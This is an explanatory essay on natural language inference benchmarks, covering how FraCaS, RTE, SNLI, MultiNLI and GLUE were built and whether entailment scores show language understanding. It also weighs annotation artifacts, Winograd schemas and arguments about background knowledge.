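# Natural language inference as a test of language understanding: what entailment benchmarks do and do not measure

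## What is natural language inference, and how are its benchmarks made?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of reading two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and deciding whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for handling human language, have used the task since the 1990s to test how much of a text's meaning such systems capture.

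A simple case comes from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to the people who wrote their dataset. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses go with it:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
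| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

Anyone who accepts that two dogs are running through a field should also accept that there are animals outdoors. The dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick, so the premise neither entails nor contradicts the second hypothesis. It does contradict the hypothesis that the pets are sitting on a couch, because dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. The order of the sentences matters, since "There are animals outdoors" does not entail that two dogs are running through a field. The animals could be cows. Even this easy example requires the reader to know, without being told, that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors, and to assume that "the pets" are the same two dogs.

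Natural language inference (NLI) is also called recognising textual entailment (RTE), and many papers treat the two names as synonyms. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, prefers RTE because question answering and sentiment analysis are also inference from language. Some critics object to the word "entailment" because in formal semantics it means that the hypothesis is true in every possible circumstance in which the premise is true, and NLI uses a weaker standard. The working definition in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) requires only that a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Researchers disagree about how much background knowledge that person may use.

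### From 346 problems to half a million pairs

Linguists wrote the first well-known test set by hand. It came out of FraCaS, a European project of the mid-1990s on formal theories of meaning. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues proposed it in *Using the Framework* (1996) as a way to evaluate semantic theories as well as NLP systems. The set has 346 problems under nine headings, and almost half of them concern quantifiers (words like "every" and "few") or references to time. Each original problem ended in a yes-or-no question. MacCartney later turned these questions into statements in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, so the problems now look much like the dogs example.

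Many of the problems differ only slightly from one another. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail that no delegate finished the report, because a delegate may have finished late. Both hypotheses drop "on time", but changing "some" to "no" makes the inference invalid. The answers were yes (52%), don't know (27%) and no (9%), and the rest were qualified replies such as "Yes, on one reading".

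The next series of datasets started from practical applications. To answer "Who painted 'The Scream'?" using a news sentence that mentions "'The Scream' by Edvard Munch", a system must recognise that the sentence entails "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'". Search engines and automatic summarisers face versions of the same problem, so Dagan and colleagues proposed testing it separately. For the first RTE challenge, in 2005, annotators collected pairs from seven such applications, mostly using news text. The resulting dataset had 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test, half of them True and half False. A second judge agreed with the first on about 80% of the candidates. The organisers discarded the rest, along with another 13% that looked controversial. Removing this third of the original pairs partly explains the high agreement that outside teams later reported with the official answers.

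In these early challenges, the label "false" covered both hypotheses that the premise contradicts and hypotheses that it leaves open. One premise from 2008 reports that falling food prices pushed down British inflation, and its hypothesis, that food prices are on the increase, is wrong given the premise. Another reports that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp, and its hypothesis, that the tornado killed four boy scouts, might be right. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes an optional pilot task that separated the two cases. The distinction entered the main task in 2008, according to *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues), which gave the RTE series three labels instead of two. The FraCaS linguists had used three answers twelve years earlier.

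SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) followed in 2014. Marelli, Menini and colleagues, in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, built it for systems that represent a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs and then combine word meanings into sentence meanings. They simplified the language to suit these systems, for instance by replacing names with common nouns. This fits a complaint by Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, in *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, that the main NLI datasets seem to follow the approach that dominated the field when they were made. The two largest, SNLI and MultiNLI, appeared when neural networks, which need a great many examples to learn from, were taking over.

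| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of premises | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | 1996 | 346 problems | written by linguists | yes, no, don't know |
| PASCAL RTE | from 2005 | 1,367 pairs in the first challenge, 1,000 in the fourth | mostly news and web text | two; three from 2008 |
| SICK | 2014 | about 10,000 pairs | captions of photos and videos, altered by rule | three |
| SNLI | 2015 | 570,152 pairs | photo captions | three |
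| MultiNLI | 2018 | about 433,000 pairs | ten genres of speech and writing | three |

### How workers wrote SNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) was created to address the small size of older datasets and a problem with their labels. If a premise reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and a hypothesis reports that a boat sank in the Atlantic, the two contradict each other if they describe the same event but are neutral if they describe different ones. Bowman and colleagues point out that neither assumption works in every case. If the sentences are always assumed to describe different events, almost the only contradictions left involve sweeping universal claims. If they are always assumed to describe the same event, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about an appointment to the US Supreme Court. Bowman and colleagues addressed this by tying both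 sentences to a single photograph.

The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw one caption without the photo. From that caption and general knowledge of the world, the worker wrote three alternative captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Workers wrote each caption to fit a label set in advance, so the three labels came out in nearly equal numbers.

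About 2,500 people took part. A help page warned them not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had tried. There was no minimum length, and the hypotheses averaged 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 14.1 for the premises. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that hypotheses written for a requested label in this way also contain clues to that label.

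About a tenth of the pairs went through a second stage, in which four more people read the premise and hypothesis and each picked a label. The researchers deleted an early batch of these labels because it contained random guessing, and they restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. With the writer's own label, each checked pair had five labels. If at least three agreed, their choice became the gold label, the answer a benchmark counts as correct. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority. They remain in the files with a dash in place of a label, and evaluations normally skip them.

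A gold label doesn't show how many annotators disagreed with it. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The gold label is neutral, and a system that answers "entailment" loses as much credit as it would on a pair where all five people agreed. All five agreed on 58% of the checked pairs. On 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the person who wrote the hypothesis.

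Every pair in SNLI's development and test sets went through the second stage, but more than half a million training pairs did not and have only the label their writer intended. If the checked pairs are typical, a majority of readers would reject roughly one in fifteen of those labels.

### What MultiNLI changed

By 2017 the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) attributes this partly to SNLI's use of photo captions. People describing a photograph seldom need words like "yesterday", "know" or "should", so a system could fail to handle time, belief and obligation and lose almost no accuracy. The Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI), formally published in 2018, was made with SNLI's method, but its premises come from ten kinds of American English, including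 telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fundraising letters, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission.

The instructions needed new wording because there was no photo to refer to. In the version for most non-fiction, workers were told that the line they were given would describe "a situation or event". They were asked to write one sentence that was "definitely correct" about it, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". The prompt had five versions, including one just for the 9/11 report because of its emotional content. The 387 workers came through a different platform.

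The new wording applies the idea of a shared scene to sentences that often don't describe one. For example, one premise reads, in full, "I am a lacto-vegetarian." Its hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." It is unclear what the "situation" is here, or whether it includes a lacto-vegetarian's reasons. Most annotators chose neutral and one chose entailment. Even with such material, all five labels matched on 58.2% of the checked MultiNLI pairs, practically the same share as in SNLI, where the premises are captions.

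MultiNLI also tests how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of text. Only five of its ten genres appear in the training data. The *matched* test set uses those five, and the *mismatched* set uses the others. Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, then one of the strongest neural systems for the task, and it did almost as well on the mismatched set (72.1%) as on the matched set (72.3%). The same system, still trained on MultiNLI, got only 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below the 86.7% reached by a version trained on SNLI itself. This gap may exist entirely because SNLI uses captions, which are an unusual genre. But the two datasets also had different workers and instructions, and we can't separate the effects of these differences using these results.

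### Reading a score

Developers train a system on the training set, compare versions of it on the development (or validation) set, and report its accuracy, the percentage of correct labels, on a separate test set. In SNLI, each caption appears in only one of the three sets, so the training set contains no test premises.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual one is the majority-class baseline, the score a program would get by always giving the most common label. On SNLI, this baseline is 34.3%. In the 2008 RTE challenge, half the pairs were entailments, so always answering "entailment" would have scored 50%. The average entry in that challenge's three-way task scored 50.65%, and the best scored 68.5%.

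The majority baseline, which is the score from always guessing the most common label, also depends on the number of labels. Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailment" label so that they could run older two-way systems on SNLI, and this raised the baseline to 66%. A simple program that counted the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other then scored 71.9%. That score would have been impressive for such a crude method on the three-way task, but on the two-way task it was only about six points above the baseline.

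A benchmark score also depends on how much of the benchmark the system has already seen. Since about 2018 most systems have been language models that first learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled text. To fine-tune such a model, developers train it further on labelled pairs from the benchmark. In few-shot testing they leave the model as it is and put a few worked examples in its prompt. A model fine-tuned on SNLI has processed hundreds of thousands of hypotheses written by the same workers under the same instructions, and can pick up those workers' habits along with whatever it learns about inference. A few worked examples reveal much less about those habits. Researchers still test recent models on the old pairs, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses the development sets of both SNLI and MultiNLI. But a fine-tuned score from 2018 and a few-shot score from 2024 are different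 measurements even when the pairs are identical.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), was one of two collections of tests that made NLI a standard measure of progress. It combined nine existing English tasks. Developers ran their systems on the test data and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored them and ranked the systems by their average score. The test labels for several of the tasks had never been public.

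Four of GLUE's nine tasks were inference tasks. One was MultiNLI, and another combined data from four RTE challenges and reduced the labels to two. The other two, QNLI and WNLI, were converted from other tests. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the system must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. WNLI starts from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It replaces the pronoun with a possible referent and uses the result as the hypothesis. All nine tasks had equal weight, so WNLI's 146 test pairs counted as much as MultiNLI's 20,000. WNLI was so hard at first that many teams submitted the majority label for every pair.

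GLUE also included 1,100 NLI examples for diagnosis, which did not count towards its average score. Their design follows FraCaS: experts wrote sentence pairs to isolate particular features of language, and labelled each pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse is neutral.

Scores on GLUE, the main benchmark, climbed quickly. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model and 80.2 for Google's BERT, both from 2018. By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above an estimate of 87.1 for people without special training. Systems still trailed people on some parts of the benchmark. On the RTE data, the best systems had risen from near chance to 86.3%, almost eight points below people. On the diagnostic examples, which experts wrote to test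 specific inferences, they reached a correlation of 0.42 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.80 for human annotators, and they did no better than guessing on some features of language.

SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks, replaced GLUE. It dropped MultiNLI, kept RTE, and added a second inference task from the CommitmentBank, a collection of short texts in which one clause is embedded in another, such as "they are setting a trend" in "do you think they are setting a trend?" The system must judge whether the writer or speaker is committed to the inner clause being true. The task has only 250 training and 250 test examples, and it includes only items on which annotators agreed more than 80% of the time. SuperGLUE also kept the diagnostic examples but merged neutral and contradiction into one label.

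According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field had come to treat this style of benchmark as a general marker of progress because the creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE had presented them as evaluations of "general-purpose" language understanding. Under this framing, success on the chosen tasks would count as progress towards understanding language as a whole.

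## Why should judging entailment be a test of understanding?

The idea that skill at inference indicates understanding is about two decades older than GLUE. Cooper and colleagues stated its strongest form in the FraCaS report of 1996, where they wrote that inferential ability is both a sign of semantic competence and "centrally constitutive of it". On this view, drawing the right conclusions from a sentence is part of knowing what it means. Suppose someone accepts that every delegate left early and that Smith was a delegate, but sees no reason to think that Smith left early. It would be odd to say that this person understands "every" and is just bad at reasoning. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best way to test a system's grasp of meaning is to give it a text and a second sentence, and ask whether the sentence follows from the text.

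### Inference as part of meaning

Part of their case came from semantic theories, many of which turn a sentence into a formula in a logical language. The formula is more useful than the sentence because a program can compute what follows from it, so building formulas is useless if the system never draws conclusions from them.

Readers also draw inferences earlier, while they are still working out what a sentence means. A phrase of fewer than twenty words can have thousands of possible readings, once each word's possible meanings are combined with the possible ways of parsing the phrase. Readers rarely notice this ambiguity. Cooper and colleagues thought this was because readers rule out the unintended meanings as inconsistent or implausible, which is itself a kind of inference. If they were right, a system that couldn't draw inferences would often fail to find the right meaning.

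Bowman and colleagues later repeated the claim when they introduced SNLI, calling entailment and contradiction central to all aspects of meaning, from single words to whole texts. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues went further and equated understanding a sentence with understanding what follows from it and what it follows from.

The FraCaS linguists were more cautious about their own test, warning that solving the problems in their short form perhaps shouldn't count for much, because each problem includes just the few sentences the system needs. They considered it much harder to find the relevant sentences in a long report and ignore the rest. They also wanted the test to include conclusions that don't follow, since a test with only valid inferences would be easy to cheat.

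### One task in place of many

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini made a more practical case in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). People can express the same fact in many different ways, and nearly every language application has to cope with this. Researchers in each area were solving the problem separately, often without knowing of methods that another area had already developed. Dagan and colleagues argued that the applications shared a core that researchers could test on its own:

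| Application | Premise | Hypothesis | What entailment would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" | "Peugeot manufactures cars" | The text answers "What does Peugeot manufacture?" |
| Information extraction (filling a database from text) | "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" | "Guerrillas killed a civilian" | The sentence belongs in a list of killings of civilians |
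| Summarisation | The sentences already in a summary | A sentence that might go in next | The new sentence is redundant |
| Evaluation of machine translation | The system's translation | A human translation | The system's version is correct, if entailment also holds in reverse |

A separate test also makes failures easier to interpret. A translation system might understand an English sentence and still produce bad French. Williams and colleagues argued that most applications mix understanding with other hard problems, such as producing a complex output (structured prediction) or retrieving stored information (memory access). An NLI system only has to choose a label, but they argued that to choose well it must represent the meanings of the two sentences, including quantities, tense, belief, possibility and what each pronoun refers to.

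The opposite problem is that an application can make a system look better than it is. *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding* (Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues, 2003) points out that a dialogue system with a good model of its task can respond appropriately despite weak language processing. A train-booking program, for instance, can handle many requests by picking out two cities and a time. Entailment doesn't depend on how the text will be used, so a system judging it can't rely on such a model.

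These are good reasons for a shared test, but recasting an application as entailment covers only part of it. An entailment system can confirm that a text supports "Peugeot manufactures cars", but another component has to find the text and propose "cars" as the answer. Dagan and colleagues warned that results on their data "do not predict directly" how well a system would perform in an application, partly because they had chosen difficult pairs and made half of them true. The shared test also wasn't used as they had hoped. According to Poliak, researchers mostly built models to do well on the RTE datasets and seldom used the datasets to evaluate systems built for other purposes.

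The recasting is still used, now to check what language models write. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used it to grade long answers to factual questions. If the reference answer is "yes" and a model writes that two film-makers are "of the same nationality", a grader that looks for matching words marks the answer wrong. Balamurali and Cheng gave an existing NLI model the question and the generated answer as the premise, and the question and the reference answer as the hypothesis, and used its estimated probability of entailment as the score. They combined this score with a check for whether the reference answer appears word for word in the generated one.

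On 3,000 answers that people had also graded, the NLI model and GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model from 2024, each agreed with the people 83.6% of the time. Adding the word check raised the NLI model's figure to 84.5%. (The abstract gives 89.9%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) The crudest graders in the comparison rejected nearly every answer and still agreed with people about 28.5% of the time, which implies that people accepted roughly 73% of the answers and that a grader that accepted everything would have scored about the same. The NLI model clearly does better than that, at a small fraction of GPT-4o's cost. It can be a useful grader without understanding the answers, as long as it usually agrees with people who do.

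### The knowledge behind an ordinary inference

The most ambitious argument for NLI concerns common sense. It goes like this:

1. Ordinary inferences from one text to another rest on knowledge that neither text states.
2. Pairs drawn from unrestricted text call for an enormous range of such knowledge, and nobody can list in advance which pieces will come up.
3. A system that judges these pairs correctly, whatever they are about, must therefore have the knowledge and be able to apply it to sentences it has never met.
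4. Having this knowledge and applying it to what one reads is a large part of understanding.
5. A system that judges entailment correctly across unrestricted text therefore has a large part of what understanding requires.

One pair from the first RTE challenge shows how much an easy inference can involve. The premise is "Cavern Club sessions paid the Beatles £15 evenings and £5 lunchtime." The hypothesis is "The Beatles perform at Cavern Club at lunchtime." The official answer is True, and most readers would agree at once. To get there by reasoning, a system needs at least the following:

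| Knowledge | Why the inference needs it |
|---|---|
| **Language** | |
| A "session" can be a musical performance | It can also be a meeting or a sitting of parliament |
| "Cavern Club sessions" are sessions at the Cavern Club | The same construction in "jazz sessions" gives the type of music |
| "Paid" has the sense it has in "the job pays well" | A session cannot hand over money |
| "£5 lunchtime" is short for "paid the Beatles £5 for each lunchtime session" | The second amount has no verb of its own |
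| "Perform" can mean playing music to an audience | The word doesn't occur in the premise |
| **The world** | |
| The Beatles were a band | Otherwise they might be the club's cleaners |
| Clubs pay bands for playing there | The premise mentions money but no playing |
| People who report a lunchtime fee usually do so because lunchtime sessions took place | A price list can include things that nobody buys |
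| **The task** | |
| The annotators were to ignore tense | The premise is about the past and the hypothesis is in the present |

The answer in the last row depends on a convention of the dataset. A reader who understood both sentences perfectly but didn't know the convention could reasonably answer False, since the Beatles no longer perform anywhere.

Cooper and colleagues had worked through a similar case. A reader who is told that "Everyone of us kicks the bucket sooner or later" and that Socrates is like any of us can conclude that Socrates will some day be dead and buried. The reader has to know what the idiom means, who "us" refers to, and that the ancient Greeks normally buried their dead. No list of such knowledge is ever complete, because each item rests on others. This makes the argument attractive, since it is hard to see how anyone could supply all this knowledge to a system one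 fact at a time.

It is debatable whether understanding language includes applying world knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant won't see that an instruction to uproot one is an instruction to uproot the other. Condoravdi and colleagues call this a failure of botanical knowledge, not of language understanding. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, whom Poliak quotes, also held in 2005 that a system must cope with inferences before it can be said to understand language, but that it isn't responsible for knowing what goes on in the world.

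Cooper and colleagues doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the meaning of a word from knowledge about the world. That people who dance also move could be a fact about the word "dancing" or a fact about the world. They gave the example of a vehicle that is like a car in every way except that it has runners instead of wheels. Most people wouldn't call it an automobile, so having wheels seems to be part of the word's meaning, although it is also a fact about how people build vehicles for roads. If they are right, a test of word meaning will always test some world knowledge too. That supports the argument from common sense, but it also means that we can't tell from a wrong answer which of the two was missing.

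### From all possible pairs to a finite test

The argument from common sense is about a system that judges pairs correctly whatever they are about. A benchmark contains a fixed number of pairs, usually from a few sources. It is therefore important to separate two claims:

- Perfect performance on all possible pairs requires understanding.
- A high score on a finite sample of pairs shows understanding.

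The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For any finite test, a table could list each pair with its correct label, and a program that looked up its answers there would score 100% without understanding anything. No finite table could cover all possible pairs, because there is no limit to the number of sentences people can write. A program of finite size that handled all of them would need some general method, and the argument from common sense is a claim about what that method would have to include.

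Real systems aren't supposed to have a list of the test answers, but they can use rules that work on many pairs for reasons unrelated to meaning. In the Beatles example, every word of the hypothesis except "perform" and "at" also occurs in the premise. A program that answered True whenever most of the words matched would get this pair right without any of the knowledge in the table.

Such rules can produce respectable scores. Suppose a rule gives the right label on 80% of a benchmark's pairs, and the system guesses at random among three labels on the rest. Its expected accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 1/3, or about 86.7%, which is also the ESIM system's score on SNLI. ESIM may not have worked this way, but we can't rule that out from the score alone. Some classifiers do well even with the premise hidden.

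A larger sample from the same source wouldn't solve this problem. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 pairs, so for a system that scores 88.6%, the margin of error from random sampling is only about 0.6 percentage points. The score is already a precise estimate of how the system does on pairs like those in SNLI, but the argument from common sense depends on how it does on pairs of every kind.

A system can score close to 90% on one dataset and do poorly on another. In *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning* (2019), Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis describe tests in which neural networks trained on one dataset had to label another. The best of the four systems, when trained on SNLI, scored 88.6% on SNLI but only 61.7% on MultiNLI and 55.8% on SICK. Some of this drop may come from differences in how the datasets' makers asked people to label pairs, which a system has no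 information about. Even so, a system that had learned to judge entailment in general should not lose more than 30 points on SICK's simple sentences about everyday scenes. These systems predate today's large language models, so the result doesn't show how well newer models transfer.

No system could meet the standard of perfect performance anyway, and neither could a person. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that natural language can express everything that first-order logic can (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"). Logicians proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every pair of statements in that logic, whether one follows from the other. So it can't be a requirement for understanding that one gets every pair right. What a benchmark can offer is evidence, and the amount of evidence depends on a ratio:

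odds of understanding after seeing the score = odds before × (probability of the score if the system understands ÷ probability of the score if it doesn't)

This simplifies understanding to all or nothing, but it makes the problem clear. If 95% of systems that understand would reach a given score, and 90% of systems that rely on superficial rules would too, the ratio is about 1.06 and the score is almost no evidence of understanding. If only 5% of the systems that rely on superficial rules would reach it, the ratio is 19. Making a test harder raises this ratio only if superficial rules fail on the added pairs.

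Low scores are in some ways more informative than high ones. Condoravdi and colleagues proposed that detecting entailment and contradiction is necessary for understanding text, but explicitly not sufficient. In their example, one report of a bombing states that no civilians were killed and another states that two civilians died. Anyone who can't see that these reports conflict has misunderstood at least one of them. But a single low benchmark score should still be interpreted carefully, since a system may also lose points because of unfamiliar instructions or doubtful labels.

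They compared using a misleading test to evaluating a measles cure by counting spots, when covering the spots with make-up would also lower the count. They thought inference was different because it seems to be part of understanding, not a side effect of it. That view of inference is reasonable, but a label is only the result of an inference, and systems can produce the same label in other ways.

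A single overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of inference a system got right. Poliak (2020) makes this criticism in *Revisiting Recognizing Textual Entailment for Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, but still considers entailment an ideal format for evaluation because it applies equally to systems built for different tasks. He proposes building separate sets of entailment pairs for separate abilities, such as understanding puns or judging whether an event really happened.

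### Are pronoun puzzles a better test?

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They thought that textual entailment was "on the right track". Entailment questions can be about anything, ordinary people find them easy, and a program can't avoid answering by making a joke. They nevertheless preferred puzzles like this one:

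> "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

The person taking the test has to say which of the two objects is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Every Winograd schema has a special word like this, whose replacement reverses the answer.

One of the complaints about RTE in "The Winograd Schema Challenge" is that RTE's notion of entailment is unclear. In the paper's example, the premise reports that the police recovered Norway's most famous painting, "The Scream" by Edvard Munch, and the hypothesis is that the painting was worth more than $1,000. The premise entails this by the RTE definition, since nearly everyone who reads it would think the hypothesis very likely, but not in the strict logical sense. A Winograd schema avoids the issue because the test-taker only has to say what a word refers to.

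But the schemas also rely on judgements of likelihood. In the puzzle that gave them their name, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the reader has to decide who feared it. Levesque and colleagues admit that it could have been the demonstrators, but they think this reading is too far-fetched to occur to an ordinary person, and they recommend leaving out any schema whose answer isn't obvious. The RTE organisers dealt with doubtful pairs in much the same way. The question in a schema is clearer, but the correct answer still depends on what people find plausible.

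Levesque and colleagues also complained that the RTE items were too easy. In one item from 2010, the premise is that at least 35 people were killed in three explosions, and the hypothesis is that at least 30 were. They thought it would be too generous to credit a system with human-level intelligence for answering such questions. This is a fair criticism of those items, but it isn't a reason to give up the format, since Winograd schemas can be turned into entailment pairs, as in GLUE's WNLI task.

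The special word is the most valuable part of their proposal. The two versions of a schema have nearly the same words in the same order but opposite answers, so a rule based on word order or general vocabulary should get one right and the other wrong. This lowers the probability, in the ratio above, that a system without understanding will score high. The idea also works for NLI, and FraCaS already had pairs of problems in which changing "some" to "no" changes the answer.

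The later history of the challenge suggests that even this protection has limits. Levesque and colleagues believed that access to a large collection of English text would probably not help much. In the first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% of the answers right and nobody won a prize, according to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. By 2019, language models trained on huge collections of text and then on similar puzzles were scoring above 90%. These models may have picked up the relevant common sense from text, or the puzzles may have contained more statistical clues than their writers had noticed. Levesque and colleagues knew of this danger. In their example, a racecar zooms past a school bus because it was "going so fast", and the association between racecars and speed gives away the answer. A score above 90% doesn't settle which explanation is right, so the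 Winograd challenge has the same problem of sufficiency as NLI.

### Can a test made of text reach meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and the intentions people use them to communicate, which are usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn this relation, however much text it has, because it has access only to the forms.

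Bender and Koller illustrate this with an intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. Two stranded people use the cable to send each other messages. The octopus knows no English and has never seen life on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the two. Its small talk is convincing, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. They argue that the octopus could not give useful help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

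If they are right, NLI has an obvious weakness as a test, because its premises and hypotheses are all text and nothing in it requires a system to connect a word with an object. Condoravdi and colleagues had noticed this in 2003. They wrote that understanding a text involves both relating it to the world, by knowing what things would have to be like for it to be true, and relating it to other texts. Detecting entailments directly measures only the second ability.

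They replied that logic connects the two abilities. Logicians can define entailment in terms of situations, so that a conclusion follows if it is true in every situation in which the premises are true. They can also define it by rules for deriving one sentence from another, without mentioning situations. For first-order logic, the two definitions give the same results. A system that applied the right rules to sentences would therefore also keep track of which situations are possible, even if it had never been in one.

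This reply only partly succeeds, because the rules don't determine what the words refer to. A language could be exactly like English except that "dog" means cat and "cat" means dog. In both languages, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." Sentences about barking would reveal the difference, unless "bark" and "meow" had also changed places, and similar swaps could be made through the rest of the vocabulary. A system that knew every entailment would know how all the words relate to one another, but it could still have no way to pick out a dog.

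Whether it would then lack understanding depends on what counts as understanding. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues mention a distinction by the philosopher Diego Marconi (1997) between the inferential side of a word's meaning, which lets people draw conclusions from sentences that contain it, and the referential side, which lets them recognise the things it applies to. People often have one without the other. Many people who know that belladonna is a poisonous plant couldn't find it in a hedge, but they still understand a warning not to eat it. On this view, Bender and Koller's objection shows that entailment tests leave out the referential side of meaning, but not that they fail to test the inferential side.

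Bender and Koller would probably answer that the person who can't recognise belladonna has at least seen other plants, while the octopus has seen nothing on land. But their example also implies a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence has gone against it. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, and about many situations that the people who built them never thought of. One could reply that the internet, unlike the messages between two islanders, contains a great deal of text about bears, but this makes the objection much weaker because it concedes that enough text can in practice make up for a lack of experience. The remaining claim is that such a system doesn't mean anything by its answers, which no entailment score could confirm or refute. The objection also doesn't directly apply to the many current models that learn from images as well as text.

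## How much background knowledge does entailment require?

The argument from common sense assumes that judging entailment requires much knowledge that neither text states. Researchers have argued since 2005 about how much of that knowledge the definition of entailment should allow. Whether the benchmarks test this knowledge also depends on how many of their pairs require it, and more recent studies have tried to count those pairs.

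### What a typical reader would infer

Under the RTE criterion, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer from it that the hypothesis is most likely true. The criterion assumes that this reader has an ordinary understanding of language and "common background knowledge". According to the annotator guidelines that Poliak quotes, the premise must in principle fully entail the hypothesis, so a pair is False if the premise leaves any part of the hypothesis unsupported. But annotators were also supposed to answer True when the inference was "very probable (but not completely certain)".

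A definition of entailment has to allow some background knowledge. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives an example with the premise "There are Algerians in Paris" and the hypothesis "There are Algerians in France". Nearly everyone would accept this inference, but it isn't logically guaranteed, because Paris could come to belong to another country. Someone who thinks that Paris is in Italy could also believe the premise and reject the hypothesis. A definition that ruled out all background knowledge would therefore reject the inference.

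Korman and colleagues change the RTE criterion from what a typical reader would infer to what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring. If most readers of a report about an arrest assumed that the suspect was guilty, the original criterion would treat the suspect's guilt as entailed, but the revised one would not.

Neither version specifies how much knowledge is "common". Under a restriction in lecture slides from the University of Washington, the premise and background knowledge must together yield the hypothesis, but the knowledge alone must not. Otherwise "Lions are dangerous" would entail "Paris is in France". This stops knowledge from replacing the premise, but doesn't limit how much knowledge a reader may add to it.

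### The dispute between Zaenen, Karttunen, Crouch and Manning

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch, then at the Palo Alto Research Center, objected in 2005 that the RTE data mixed several kinds of inference under one label. Examples from Korman and colleagues and from Karttunen (2007), in *Word Play*, a lecture looking back on his career, show how the kinds differ:

| Kind of inference | Premise | Hypothesis | What supports it |
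|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in the linguist's sense | Bill managed to solve the problem. | Bill solved the problem. | The meaning of "managed to" |
| Conventional implicature | Bill managed to solve the problem. | Solving it was difficult in some way. | An extra commitment that comes with the choice of "managed to" |
| Conversational implicature | Most of the passengers in the crash survived. | Some of the passengers died. | The assumption that a writer would have said "all" if everyone had survived |
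| World knowledge | There are Algerians in Paris. | There are Algerians in France. | Geography |

A writer can take back some of these conclusions but not others. After writing that most of the passengers survived, a writer can add that, in fact, all of them did. Writing that Bill managed to solve the problem but didn't solve it is a contradiction. Karttunen's example "The president was able to attend the meeting" is easy to misjudge. Readers tend to conclude that the president attended, and Karttunen thinks they are entitled to if nothing suggests otherwise. But the writer can add "but decided not to" without contradiction. By the RTE criterion, the premise probably entails that the president attended, although the meaning of the words doesn't guarantee it.

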